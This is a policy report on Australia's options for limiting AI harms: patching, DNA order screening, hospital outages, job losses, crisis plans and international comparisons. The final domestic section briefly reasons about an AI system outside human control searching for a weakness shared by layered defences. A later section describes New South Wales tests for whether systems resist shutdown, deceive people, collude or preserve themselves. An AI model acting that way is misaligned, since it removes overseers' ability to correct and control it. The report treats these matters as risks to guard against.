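In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), lead author Greg Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. But he complained that nobody was in charge of the dangers of a general-purpose model, which might help both a surgeon and a hacker. Sadler wants a law that makes developers deal with those dangers. Until Australia has such a law, and whenever it fails, the people who run computer networks, laboratories, hospitals and the welfare system have to limit the harm.

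### Patching before the attack comes

Attackers with AI can exploit a new flaw within hours and combine several minor ones into a serious attack, according to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate. One flaw might reveal what software a server runs, another might expose a password, and a third might let the attacker use that password. An agency that fixed only its "critical" flaws would leave all three open, so the directorate advises organisations to patch flaws of every severity in systems connected to the internet.

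Attacks are already becoming more common. Mills (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*, reports that the directorate recorded more than 1,500 cybersecurity incidents in 2025–26, up 20 per cent, and sent more than 4,400 warnings, up 80 per cent. Better detection may explain part of both increases.

In its most unusual advice, the directorate asks company boards to accept that a hurried patch will sometimes take a website down. Suppose an agency receives 100 patches a year for a website and tests each for a week before installing it. At any moment, it will have about two known holes open (100 × 7 ÷ 365). If AI tools triple the number of flaws that researchers find, it will have nearly six. Now suppose the agency installs the original 100 patches automatically, and two of them break the site for three hours each. It loses six hours of service a year but closes most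 holes on the first day.

In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including many in Australian banks, airlines and supermarkets. The directorate therefore recommends automatic patching only where a bad patch is unlikely to do much harm or is easy to reverse. This would allow it for a website of health statistics but not for a machine that controls a patient's medication.

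Federal agencies have had some practice at limiting harm they could not prevent. In October 2026, several government websites went offline for urgent patching after researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, Information Age reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects many more such episodes. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, it warns organisations to get ready for patches that address decades of neglected maintenance.

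Old systems are harder to protect because their makers may no longer issue patches. The directorate tells organisations to make a daily list of everything they expose to the internet, remove what they don't need and replace what is no longer supported. Federal agencies must already meet a basic security standard, the Essential Eight, but some don't, so more guidance is unlikely to help. The government could give the directorate a budget to scan every agency's public systems and the power to disconnect any that go unpatched for too long. Disconnecting the Medicare statistics portal would have deprived researchers of a few days of data, but a minister should decide whether to disconnect a system that pays pensions.

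Australia's critical infrastructure law requires private operators such as power companies and large hospitals to manage risks to their systems and report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that the law does not treat frontier computing and running AI models as a separate source of risk. A power company may therefore have duties that the supplier of its AI model does not. Extending the law to essential AI suppliers would let officials get information from them and, in some emergencies, direct them.

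Officials and their critics disagree about whether defenders need the best AI. The Department of Home Affairs tells agencies that they can stay protected without frontier models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the US government to work with companies that know models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 when it sets minimum standards for the software it buys. Australia's minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses before others do.

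Much of this disagreement is about timing. The Signals Directorate recommends using AI to look for flaws, but only in the medium term, after the basics, and iTnews notes that the Home Affairs advisory does not ban advanced models. The advisory is probably right for an agency that runs only standard commercial software, since the supplier will look for the flaws. But an agency that writes its own programs has no supplier to do this. One federal team with a frontier model could check that code for every department, and would need far fewer scarce specialists than separate teams.

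Some attacks will succeed anyway. On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries told organisations to rehearse containing a breach, according to Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026). Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio said defenders could not keep up with patches before AI and certainly would not now. Illumio sells software for containing breaches, so he has a reason to say this, but the directorate's guidance partly supports him. It advises organisations to separate their systems so a break-in at one does not spread, and to keep tested backups that an intruder can't delete.

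### Checking who buys DNA

A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, many of them overseas. A supplier can screen an order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, checking who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The large suppliers already do this voluntarily.

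In May 2026, more than 125 AI experts, biosecurity experts and members of the public sent the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, a letter that the industry department later released (DISR, 2026). They pointed out that Australia's import permits do not require buyers of DNA to use a supplier that screens orders. The Director of Biosecurity could add that condition under existing law. They also asked for background checks on people who import higher-risk DNA, and for a review of DNA made within Australia, including on benchtop machines.

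They expect the change to cost little, because suppliers screen orders by computer before dispatch and can get free tools to do it. They probably understate the work involved, because any laboratory that uses a supplier that doesn't screen orders would have to switch, and officials would have to check that suppliers do what they promise.

The condition would also do little to stop someone who ignores the permit system. Its main effect would be to give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but Australia is a small market. The United States is a much larger one, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening around the world. However, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that current American policy applies only to federally funded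 science, which gives Australia a reason to set its own condition rather than wait for Congress.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want governments to keep criminals unsure which suppliers would fill their orders. Australian officials should therefore answer importers' questions about suppliers privately and not publish a list of those that fail.

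Australian law already licenses work with genetically modified organisms and requires laboratories to register if they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. These rules work well for universities and companies, which face inspections and want to protect their reputations. They work less well against individuals acting alone, who until recently usually lacked the expertise to cause harm. The signatories argue that AI has weakened that barrier, and cite a study in which a model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That figure overstates what a novice could achieve, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But the signatories also report that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, so it is unwise to rely on the tools' makers to prevent misuse.

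The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) similarly argued for reviewing the rules on DNA. It added that Australia needs a system for reporting AI incidents so that officials can see a pattern before an attack.

If prevention fails, finding an outbreak early limits the damage. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases, and the Australian Centre for Disease Control, an independent agency since January 2026, monitors disease nationally. Reporting works less well for a new disease, because a doctor has to suspect it first. Regular genetic testing of wastewater from airports and large hospitals could reveal an unfamiliar virus sooner. If infections double every four days, finding the outbreak 12 days earlier means one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. The testing would be just as useful against a natural pandemic as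 against one caused by the misuse of AI.

### A week without the model

Banks are the best prepared to lose a supplier. Since July 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has required banks, insurers and superannuation funds to decide how long each critical service can be down, keep a register of important suppliers and test their plans. Public hospitals answer to state governments and have no equivalent national standard for their AI suppliers.

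Suppose a hospital takes 400 scans a day. A cloud-based AI model moves urgent scans to the front of the queue and drafts the reports. The radiologists can finish 420 scans a day with the model and 300 without it. These figures are illustrative.

On Monday morning the model stops responding. The immediate danger is that a scan showing bleeding in the brain may now be queued behind thirty scans of sore knees. Somebody has to ask the wards which patients can't wait and sort the list by hand. Staff can do this quickly if they have practised it, but otherwise they have to invent a method as the queue grows. The backlog reaches 100 unread scans by Monday night and 500 by Friday night.

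The model returns on Saturday, but the radiologists can finish only 20 more scans a day than arrive, so they need 25 days to clear the backlog. Postponing routine scans would let the hospital choose who waits, but it would not shorten the delay, because those patients still need their scans.

| Preparation | Scans finished per day in the outage | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
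| None | 300 | 500 | 25 |
| A weaker model on the hospital's own machines | 360 | 200 | 10 |
| Extra radiologists who add 50 scans a day until the backlog is gone | 350 | 250 | About 4 |
| Both | Up to 410 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker model cuts the backlog most during the outage, but the extra radiologists clear it faster because they keep working after the main model returns. If the outage lasted 19 days, about as long as the American suspension of Fable 5, the unprepared hospital would have 1,900 unread scans and need more than three months to recover.

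A hospital probably knows how many scans it finishes with the model, but not how many it would finish without the model. The second number may also fall over time, as radiologists get out of practice or the hospital hires fewer of them because the model makes each one more productive. State governments could make every large hospital switch off its AI tools for one quiet day a year, with extra staff present, and report what happened. The exercise would slow the hospital down for a day but give managers a measured figure to plan with. The federal government could ask the same of its own agencies, starting with those that make payments.

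### If office jobs disappear

So far, the effect of AI on Australian jobs looks small and hard to measure. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told a parliamentary committee that forecasts of the economic gains from AI are highly uncertain. The evidence does not justify a large new payment for displaced workers in 2026. But designing one now would cost little, and official figures might not show a sharp fall in jobs until months after it happened.

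The main existing support is the unemployment payment, which gives a single adult roughly A$400 a week. An accounts clerk on A$1,500 a week would lose almost three-quarters of that income once any redundancy pay ran out. A clerk whose partner earned a good wage might not receive the payment at all.

The government could prepare a temporary payment of, say, A$500 a week for up to 26 weeks, on top of existing support, for anyone who loses a job they have held for at least two years. This would cost at most A$13,000 per person, or A$780 million if 60,000 people qualified and A$7.8 billion if AI displaced ten times as many. Ministers would not need an accurate forecast of job losses, because spending would rise and fall with them. Applicants should not have to prove that AI was the cause, because employers often describe job cuts as a restructure and a worker has no way to show otherwise. Not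 requiring proof would make the scheme more expensive, since it would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

Australia has set up income support quickly before. In March 2020, the government announced JobKeeper, a pandemic wage subsidy of A$1,500 a fortnight, and employers began receiving the money in May. The program cost about A$89 billion. It paid firms to keep staff until customers came back, which would be the wrong design for jobs that software has permanently replaced, but the payroll reporting system behind it would let officials pay displaced workers just as fast.

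Retraining takes longer and helps some people more than others. The federal government has legislated for 100,000 fee-free vocational places a year from 2027, and health and community care need workers. But a 58-year-old bookkeeper may not want to become a nurse, or may not be able to live on very little while studying. Training would work better if displaced workers could keep the temporary payment until they finished a course.

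Workplace rules have received less attention. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* points out that the National AI Plan left the regulation of AI at work to two existing inquiries whose terms of reference don't mention AI. The government could amend the terms so that the inquiries consider whether employers should give notice before they replace staff with AI. Those notices would also provide earlier data than employment surveys do.

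Job losses could also reduce the tax revenue that pays for this support. Suppose a bank replaces 100 clerks on A$80,000 each with an American AI service. The government loses about A$1.45 million a year in income tax. If the service costs A$3 million a year, the bank's profit rises by A$5 million and it pays A$1.5 million more in company tax. The government is then slightly better off, before it pays any unemployment benefits. If the supplier later raises its price to A$6 million, the bank's extra tax falls to A$600,000 and the government is A$850,000 worse off. The extra A$3 million goes to a foreign company that may pay little tax in Australia.

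The damage to the budget therefore depends on how much of the saving stays in Australia, so competition between AI suppliers matters. Australia could impose a special tax on American AI services, but Canada's experience with its digital services tax suggests that Washington would retaliate. Taxing consumption more and wages less would be safer because it would not single out foreign companies, although the government would have to compensate people on low incomes.

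### Who takes charge in a crisis?

The type of hazard determines who runs Australia's response to a national emergency. PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* lists thirteen hazards, from cyber incidents to space weather, and names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official for each. AI is not on the list, so an AI failure could fall to almost any of these agencies, depending on what it damaged.

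| Event | Hazard on the list | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers | Cyber incident | Home Affairs |
| Someone uses a model to help make a virus that infects people | Public health crisis or terrorism | Health or Home Affairs |
| The virus infects cattle instead | Biosecurity crisis | Agriculture |
| Faulty AI software cuts power to a city | Energy supply crisis | The energy department |
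| AI trading agents cause a share market crash | None | National Emergency Management Agency, until ministers agree on another |

The Strategist objects that officials would be tempted to treat all of these as cyber incidents, which PM&C defines by their effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network or its data. A model that explains how to make a weapon has no such effect, so officials who used the cyber plan in response would call in the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

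In the Medicare case, officials were slow because they did not recognise that the incident was unusual. A better definition would not have been enough, because the framework's definition of a cyber incident includes "unwanted or unexpected" events and already covered a break-in that nobody intended. Participants in European crisis exercises had similar trouble. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that they spent time debating what they were facing because they had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

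China listed AI security as a potential national disaster in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and has published severity levels and a four-phase response. The Strategist proposes that Australia make AI a separate category with its own plan. Adding one would not be difficult, since PM&C added an annex on cyber incidents in September 2023. But a separate category could start a new argument about who is in charge. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the Chief Medical Officer would need to lead the response, not an expert in machine learning.

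It would make more sense to keep the existing lead agencies and write an AI plan that any of them could use. The AI Safety Institute could supply specialists to whichever agency was leading. The plan would need clear triggers, such as an agent entering a government system without permission, or the same model failing in two essential industries on one day. It would also need to distinguish attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI systems, as NIST's *AI Incident Management* does in planning guidance for American organisations. Investigators look for an intruder after an attack, but if the model has malfunctioned, they need the developer's logs and perhaps an earlier version of the model.

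The plan should also settle who can order a shutdown, including who would ask a cloud provider to block a model in Australia, and when ministers would use their emergency powers over critical infrastructure. Blocking a model would stop some of the harm but might also cut off hospitals that depend on it, so officials should work out such side effects beforehand. The National Emergency Management Agency already chairs a body that brings federal agencies, states and businesses together in a crisis. AI developers and data centre operators could join its exercises so that they and the officials know each other before an emergency.

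### Could any of this help in the worst case?

Recovery requires a functioning government and enough people to do the work, and the most extreme disasters might leave neither. More than half of the stress test's respondents thought that a loss of control over AI would be catastrophic if it happened, with "catastrophic" defined as more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage. Good Ancestors warns that existing defences are designed for human attackers with human abilities, and prefers to prevent harm by making AI safer from the start.

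The objection is sound for an AI system that is more capable than its opponents and is trying to evade them. Suppose a country has three defences that each stop half of all attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in eight gets through. But a capable system could look for a weakness the defences share, such as the same brand of software, and if it found one, more attacks could get through. Australia could disconnect its own networks, but it could not switch off copies of the system running in other countries.

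The objection is weaker for other disasters, because they vary in severity. An epidemic that officials detect early may kill hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands, and a cyberattack that reaches one hospital is much less serious than one that reaches fifty. An AI system outside human control would presumably need computers and money at first, and well-defended networks might slow it down for long enough to limit the harm. This is mostly a hope, because nobody has seen such a case.

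A government could also use resilience as an excuse to avoid regulating developers. Australia has not done so yet. Between late September and 10 November 2026, it ordered departments to review their outdated systems and announced mandatory obligations for frontier developers. Its commitment to doing both will be tested in 2027, when ministers have to find money for the outdated systems and votes for a new law.

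## How do Australia's options compare with those of other middle powers?

Few middle powers have had enough votes to pass a law that binds AI developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI, and only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were legally binding. A government's options also depend on its market, electricity, chips and allies. Australia is in the middle of the group on most of these, and its closest match is Canada.

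### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues sorted the provisions into four areas. The first is assessing the serious risks a model poses. The second is testing the model or checking its maker's claims about it. The third is legally banning certain uses or abilities, ideally with somebody responsible for noticing when a company breaks the ban. The fourth is requiring somebody to report serious harm if it happens.

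The researchers read the official documents and made one record for each relevant section. Each record shows who has the duty, whether the document is law or guidance, and how firm the wording is. If a full search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded that too, so the absence of a provision counts as a result. An AI model, Claude, helped to find and code the passages for about 80 per cent of the records, and a researcher checked each one. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The researchers identified 382 provisions in 101 documents.

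Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the areas, or fifteen if European Union law isn't counted for Germany. But ten have no binding provisions of their own, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85 binding provisions. For example, only six of the 136 provisions on testing are in binding law. Ninety allow organisations to test themselves, and most don't specify what result would count as a pass.

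Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. This is a slight overstatement, because later in the paper they count South Korea's AI law as imposing such a duty.

Incident reporting is the weakest area. Only three provisions in the sample have both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report harm from their own use of generative AI.

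These counts measure how much governments have written and are weak evidence of how well the rules work. A long guidance document adds more provisions than a short, strict law. The counts also exclude rules about near misses, as well as defence and national security, where much of the work on weapons and cyberattacks probably takes place. The four areas are based partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was always likely to score well.

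### Australia's 45 provisions

Australia has 45 provisions, one more than Britain and the most of any jurisdiction outside the EU. Thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions on testing come from one state, New South Wales, whose agencies must use its AI Assessment Framework. Australia's few binding provisions all apply to particular sectors. A 2024 online safety standard, for example, covers companies that supply internet services but not the developers of the models behind them. Neither of the two Australian provisions on incident reporting binds a company.

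Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting documents on 30 July 2026, more than three months before Albanese announced six obligations for frontier developers. A new count in December would show no additional binding law in Australia, because the government has not introduced a bill. If parliament passes one, Australia could become the first country outside the EU to make developers report serious incidents, although South Korea was consulting on a similar rule in the summer. Australia's planned independent evaluations would also go further than the EU's rules, which require developers to test their most powerful models but let them do the testing themselves.

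The planned regulator would also be able to act on the findings of AI evaluations. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has that power.

### Eight economies compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Market size is approximate 2025 GDP in trillions of US dollars, and "binding rules" means rules for the developers of general-purpose models.

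| | Market | Compute and energy | Place in the supply chain | Binding rules | Testing capacity | Ties to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.8 | 1.4 GW of data centres; land and sun, but a tightening grid | Rare earths; gallium planned | None; six obligations announced | Small new institute | Five Eyes, AUKUS |
| European Union | 21 | Large demand, expensive power | Only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Yes, with large fines | AI Office with legal powers but too few resources | Most members in NATO |
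| Britain | 4.0 | Expensive power, little land | Chip designs | None | Large, well-funded institute | Five Eyes, AUKUS, NATO |
| Canada | 2.3 | Land and hydroelectricity, little spare power now | Minerals | None | Small institute, expansion promised | Five Eyes, NATO |
| South Korea | 1.9 | Imports most of its fuel | Memory chips for AI processors | Yes, with tiny fines | Institute without enforcement powers | Defence treaty |
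| Japan | 4.3 | Imports most of its fuel | Chipmaking materials and machines | None with penalties | Institute; checks on government purchases | Defence treaty |
| Singapore | 0.6 | Very little land | Some chip manufacturing | None | Widely used testing tools | Security partner |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.6 | Gas, sun and state money | Investor, buys its chips | None at federal level | Financial supervisors | Defence partner |

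### Rules for developers

The EU has far more power than Australia to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Its AI Act requires them to test their models for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The threat is credible because the EU's economy is nearly twelve times the size of Australia's.

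The European rules have gaps. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline. The detailed instructions are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU has not yet adopted the formal technical standards that were supposed to follow.

South Korea, whose economy is about as big as Australia's, already has an AI law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The Act's safety rules cover systems that were trained using more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could affect people's fundamental rights on a broad scale. The law firm Cooley (2026) says that operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

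In January the Korean government believed that no model anywhere met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that training Claude Opus 4 took more than 10^26 operations, so the other two conditions probably excluded such models. The government has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. After that, a company that ignores an order to comply can be fined at most 30 million won (about US$20,300), roughly what OpenAI was spending every hour this autumn to search its records for stray agents.

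Korea's experience suggests that a country of this size can pass an AI law without driving American developers away. It is poor evidence that such a law changes how they build models, because Korea's law has so far required almost nothing of them.

Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model such as Mistral Large 2 can be covered in the EU but not in Korea. Australia would save developers and regulators some work by adopting a definition that another government already uses.

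Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and contains no penalties. Britain, Canada and Singapore have no binding rules for model developers either. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws, on online safety and crime, and none applies to companies that build general-purpose models. Australia is currently in the same position as these four countries, but its announced plans are more demanding than theirs.

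### Testing

Britain is far ahead of Australia. Its AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the technology blog hey.paris, and repeated testing has let it measure change over time. Models completed fewer than 9 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. A new institute can't build a record like that quickly, even with a large budget.

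Australia and Canada have AI safety institutes of similar size, but Canada's government has promised C$50 million to expand its institute's work. If it spends that evenly over five years and keeps the present funding, the institute's annual budget will double.

Singapore has less influence than Britain but has made itself useful to people who build products with AI. Its AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit show companies how to test an application, including against specific technical attacks. Singapore also plays a large part in writing the AI guidance of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, so its methods can spread to countries that will never have much testing capacity of their own. Australia has nothing comparable yet. The Singaporean tools are voluntary, though, and a company that uses them to find a fault in its application doesn't have to disclose it.

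None of these institutes has its own statute protecting its mission, which can matter a great deal. In June 2025, for example, without needing a vote in Congress, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology.

### Does Britain belong in this group?

Some of Britain's success may come from having Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, headquartered in London. No other middle power has this advantage. According to hey.paris, DeepMind counts as a British developer, and Britain's institute exists partly to test Britain's own companies. Schwab and colleagues, like Leicht, treat Britain as a middle power.

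Whether Britain counts as a middle power depends on what the term is for. Under the headquarters test that Schwab and colleagues use, Britain counts if the developer is Google, which is based in California, and probably doesn't if the developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The British parliament could in principle require a licence for some of the research done in London, which Australia could never do.

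Britain has more power than a typical middle power when it regulates AI development, but not when it bargains for access to models. If the US government ordered Google to withhold a model from foreigners, Britain could not count on keeping access just because some of the people who built the model work in London.

Britain may be a less reliable precedent for Australia because it has DeepMind, which gives London a supply of people who know how to build and test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired some of them. But the institute has also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement with the two American companies, so a good testing team can evidently get some access without a developer at home.

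### Hosting data centres

Australia has gone further than most of the group in proposing conditions for data centres, which cover clean power, water, emergency cuts in electricity use and the safety of AI training. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had legislated an environmental duty specific to AI, although they did not examine general energy or planning law. Singapore has been stricter about how much new capacity it allows. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and since 2022 has allowed a limited amount of new capacity, favouring efficient designs. It could do this because companies badly wanted to be there and it had little land to give them.

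Australia trails the United Arab Emirates in the scale of its data centres. In May 2025, the Emirati and American governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 GW, more than three times the capacity of all the data centres operating in Australia at the end of that year. OpenAI is one of the intended tenants. Most of the campus is still only planned, and the American government has to license the chips. But the Emirati government can move much faster than Australia's federal, state and territory governments, because it controls the land, the power company and much of the money, while the nine Australian governments disagree about gas.

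The Emirates also ask less of AI companies. Under their federal ethics principles, which are only advisory, machines should not hurt or deceive people on their own initiative. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents, and the only binding Emirati provisions they found were data protection rules inside Dubai's financial district.

A developer that wants the fewest conditions would choose Abu Dhabi. Australia should instead compete for companies that prefer a Five Eyes host, because strict security is part of what they want.

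### Bargaining for access

Australia's minerals give it less bargaining power than several of these economies have. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines that chip factories need. These goods easily pass Merchant's tests for leverage. Memory is also harder to stockpile than gallium, because new processors need new memory made to fit them.

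Schwab and colleagues scored the countries in their sample on resources, compute and chips. Japan got 6.48 out of 10, South Korea 6.05, Canada 4.50 and the Emirates 3.91. Australia got 2.81, the lowest of the seven countries compared here (the EU as a whole has no score). That score is too harsh because it doesn't weigh electricity or land separately, but it correctly reflects that Australia has almost no chip industry and has produced few notable models.

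Middle powers with more leverage than Australia have not yet gained secure access to frontier models. Japan, South Korea and Britain have all signed technology deals with the United States, but they still lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 along with everybody else. South Korea could have threatened to withhold memory chips, but that would have hurt its own exporters. It is hard to find a middle power that has achieved better results than Australia, except perhaps Britain, which has three agreements with developers.

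### Preparing for harm

There is much less evidence for comparing how well countries would cope with an AI disaster. Banking is the easiest sector to compare, because supervisors everywhere already monitor how banks use outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is formally guidance, but a bank that ignores it could lose its licence. Australian banks are already legally bound to know their important suppliers and practise for an outage, so Australia at least matches the Emirates.

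India requires organisations to report cyber incidents to its national response team within six hours, and the team's guidance specifically mentions attacks that use AI. Australia gives operators of critical infrastructure twelve hours to report the most serious incidents. India's shorter deadline is not obviously better, since people dealing with an attack may have little to report within six hours.

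### Canada made the opposite bet

Like Australia, Canada has land, energy and Five Eyes membership, and its attempt to regulate AI also failed. A bill introduced in 2022 died when parliament was suspended in January 2025. Since then, Australia has announced rules for frontier developers and wants to negotiate for access to their models, while Canada is investing in its own computing and companies.

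Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. It promises new privacy and online safety laws and more testing, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). The full text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, warns against relying on computing that could be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Eight days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreigners.

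The Canadian government expects commercial users in Canada to need 5.5 GW of AI compute by 2030. It is finalising partnerships with companies that have proposed building 850 MW under Canadian control by then, and it plans a public supercomputer. Even if all 850 MW is built on time, it will meet only about 15 per cent of the expected need. That would still give hospitals, banks and government agencies a large reserve in an emergency, although Canada will continue to import the chips.

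Canada also has Cohere. The Canadian government calls it one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world, which overstates its position, since it is below the 10^26 threshold. Cohere would still be useful if Canada lost access to American models, because its staff know how to retrain and repair a replacement. An Australian agency that downloaded an open-weight model would first have to find people with those skills.

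Canada is behind Australia on safety rules. BNN Bloomberg reported that the Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs but lacks safety details (Ha, 2026). Conservatives and independent experts called the plan "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*). An online safety bill reached parliament in June (DLA Piper, 2026), but the plan contains no equivalent of Australia's six obligations. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority is commercial success. The expert also said that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. In September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026).

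Canada may have good reason to be careful about regulating American companies. It sends most of its exports to the United States, and it has already given up a digital tax under American pressure. Australia sells far more to China than to the United States, so American tariffs would hurt it less. This gives Australia a little more freedom to regulate those companies, though it depends on the United States for defence just as much as Canada does.

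The comparison is most useful on two questions Australia has not settled. One is whether public money for domestic computing is well spent. If Canadian hospitals and companies use the new data centres, the case for a modest Australian version is stronger. If the centres go unused because American cloud services are cheaper, Australia will have learned this without spending its own money.

Another open question is whether safety conditions drive away companies that want to train models. If Australia makes such conditions law in 2027 and the next few training campuses go to Canada, opponents will blame the law, though Canada's hydroelectricity and its proximity to the companies renting the campuses could also explain the choice. But Canada's grid is currently short of spare power, and its government says the country must double its electricity infrastructure by 2050. Officials should ask the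 companies that choose Canada why they did, and check the answers against connection dates and power prices.

### What Australia could borrow

Some foreign ideas would cost Australia very little to adopt. Britain published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and it comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations. With Inspect, the Australian institute could spend its money on writing local tests instead of building the software to run them.

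South Korea requires some foreign companies without a local office to appoint a representative. The duty can apply to a company with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. Australia has about half as many people, so it might set the user threshold at 500,000. The Medicare case suggests that having staff in the country is not enough, so an Australian law should make the representative personally responsible for reaching the right official at any hour.

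When Japan's government buys generative AI, suppliers must complete check sheets about their testing. Agencies verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. The second check is valuable because a supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Because the rule requires evidence and doesn't favour Japanese suppliers, it is also harder for the US government to attack as protectionism.

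Australia could also ask developers for the safety documents they already prepare for the EU. Sharing them would take almost no extra work, so even a country with a small market could insist on it. Officials would still need enough technical knowledge to notice what was missing from a document.

Israel's financial intelligence authority has told banks and other firms to report suspicious activity that involves deepfakes or other generative AI. It did not need a new reporting system because the firms already had to report suspected money laundering. Australia's equivalent, AUSTRAC, could issue similar guidance and make AI-related reports easy to find.

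New South Wales already has one of the best ideas. Under its framework, agencies are asked to check whether they can shut an AI system down without resistance, and whether the system deceives people, colludes with other systems or tries to preserve itself. Across all twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on testing whether people can control a system, three of them in this framework. The federal government could require the same tests for its own agents. Most departments could not run them well without help, so the AI Safety Institute would have to run the difficult ones.

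Australia cannot copy some other advantages. It can adopt the wording of the EU's fines, but companies would fear them less because Australia's market is smaller. It also cannot create a company like DeepMind or a memory-chip industry within a few years, or match Singapore's proximity to its customers.

Australia also can't rely on companies to follow non-binding guidance as they do in Japan. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force. Australia tried non-binding expectations for data centres in March 2026, but by July the government had decided it needed a law.

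## What can middle powers do together?

A group of middle powers can insist on conditions that a developer would refuse from Australia alone, because the developer would lose far more by leaving all their markets than by leaving one. The members can also share the cost of testing, and a developer finds it harder to play them off against each other. These advantages are greatest for rules on reporting and testing. An agreement to halt the most advanced development would also need the United States and China.

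### The same duty in one country and in five

Australia could probably act alone in requiring developers to report incidents they already know about, because reporting costs them so little. Requiring them to look for incidents would cost them much more. In October 2026, OpenAI's search of its records was costing the equivalent of about US$180 million a year.

Suppose a developer has to run a search like this all year or lose access to the market. Suppose also, for illustration, that each country that adopts the law adds US$2 million in paperwork costs, and that the developer earns US$70 million in profit for every trillion dollars of a country's GDP. The table is in millions of US dollars a year.

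| Countries with the duty | Developer's profit there | Cost of complying | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 126 | 182 | −56 |
| Australia and Canada | 287 | 184 | 103 |
| Australia, Canada and South Korea | 420 | 186 | 234 |
| Those three, Britain and Japan | 1,001 | 190 | 811 |

The developer is better off leaving if Australia alone has the law, but complying becomes the better choice once Canada joins, because one search satisfies both countries.

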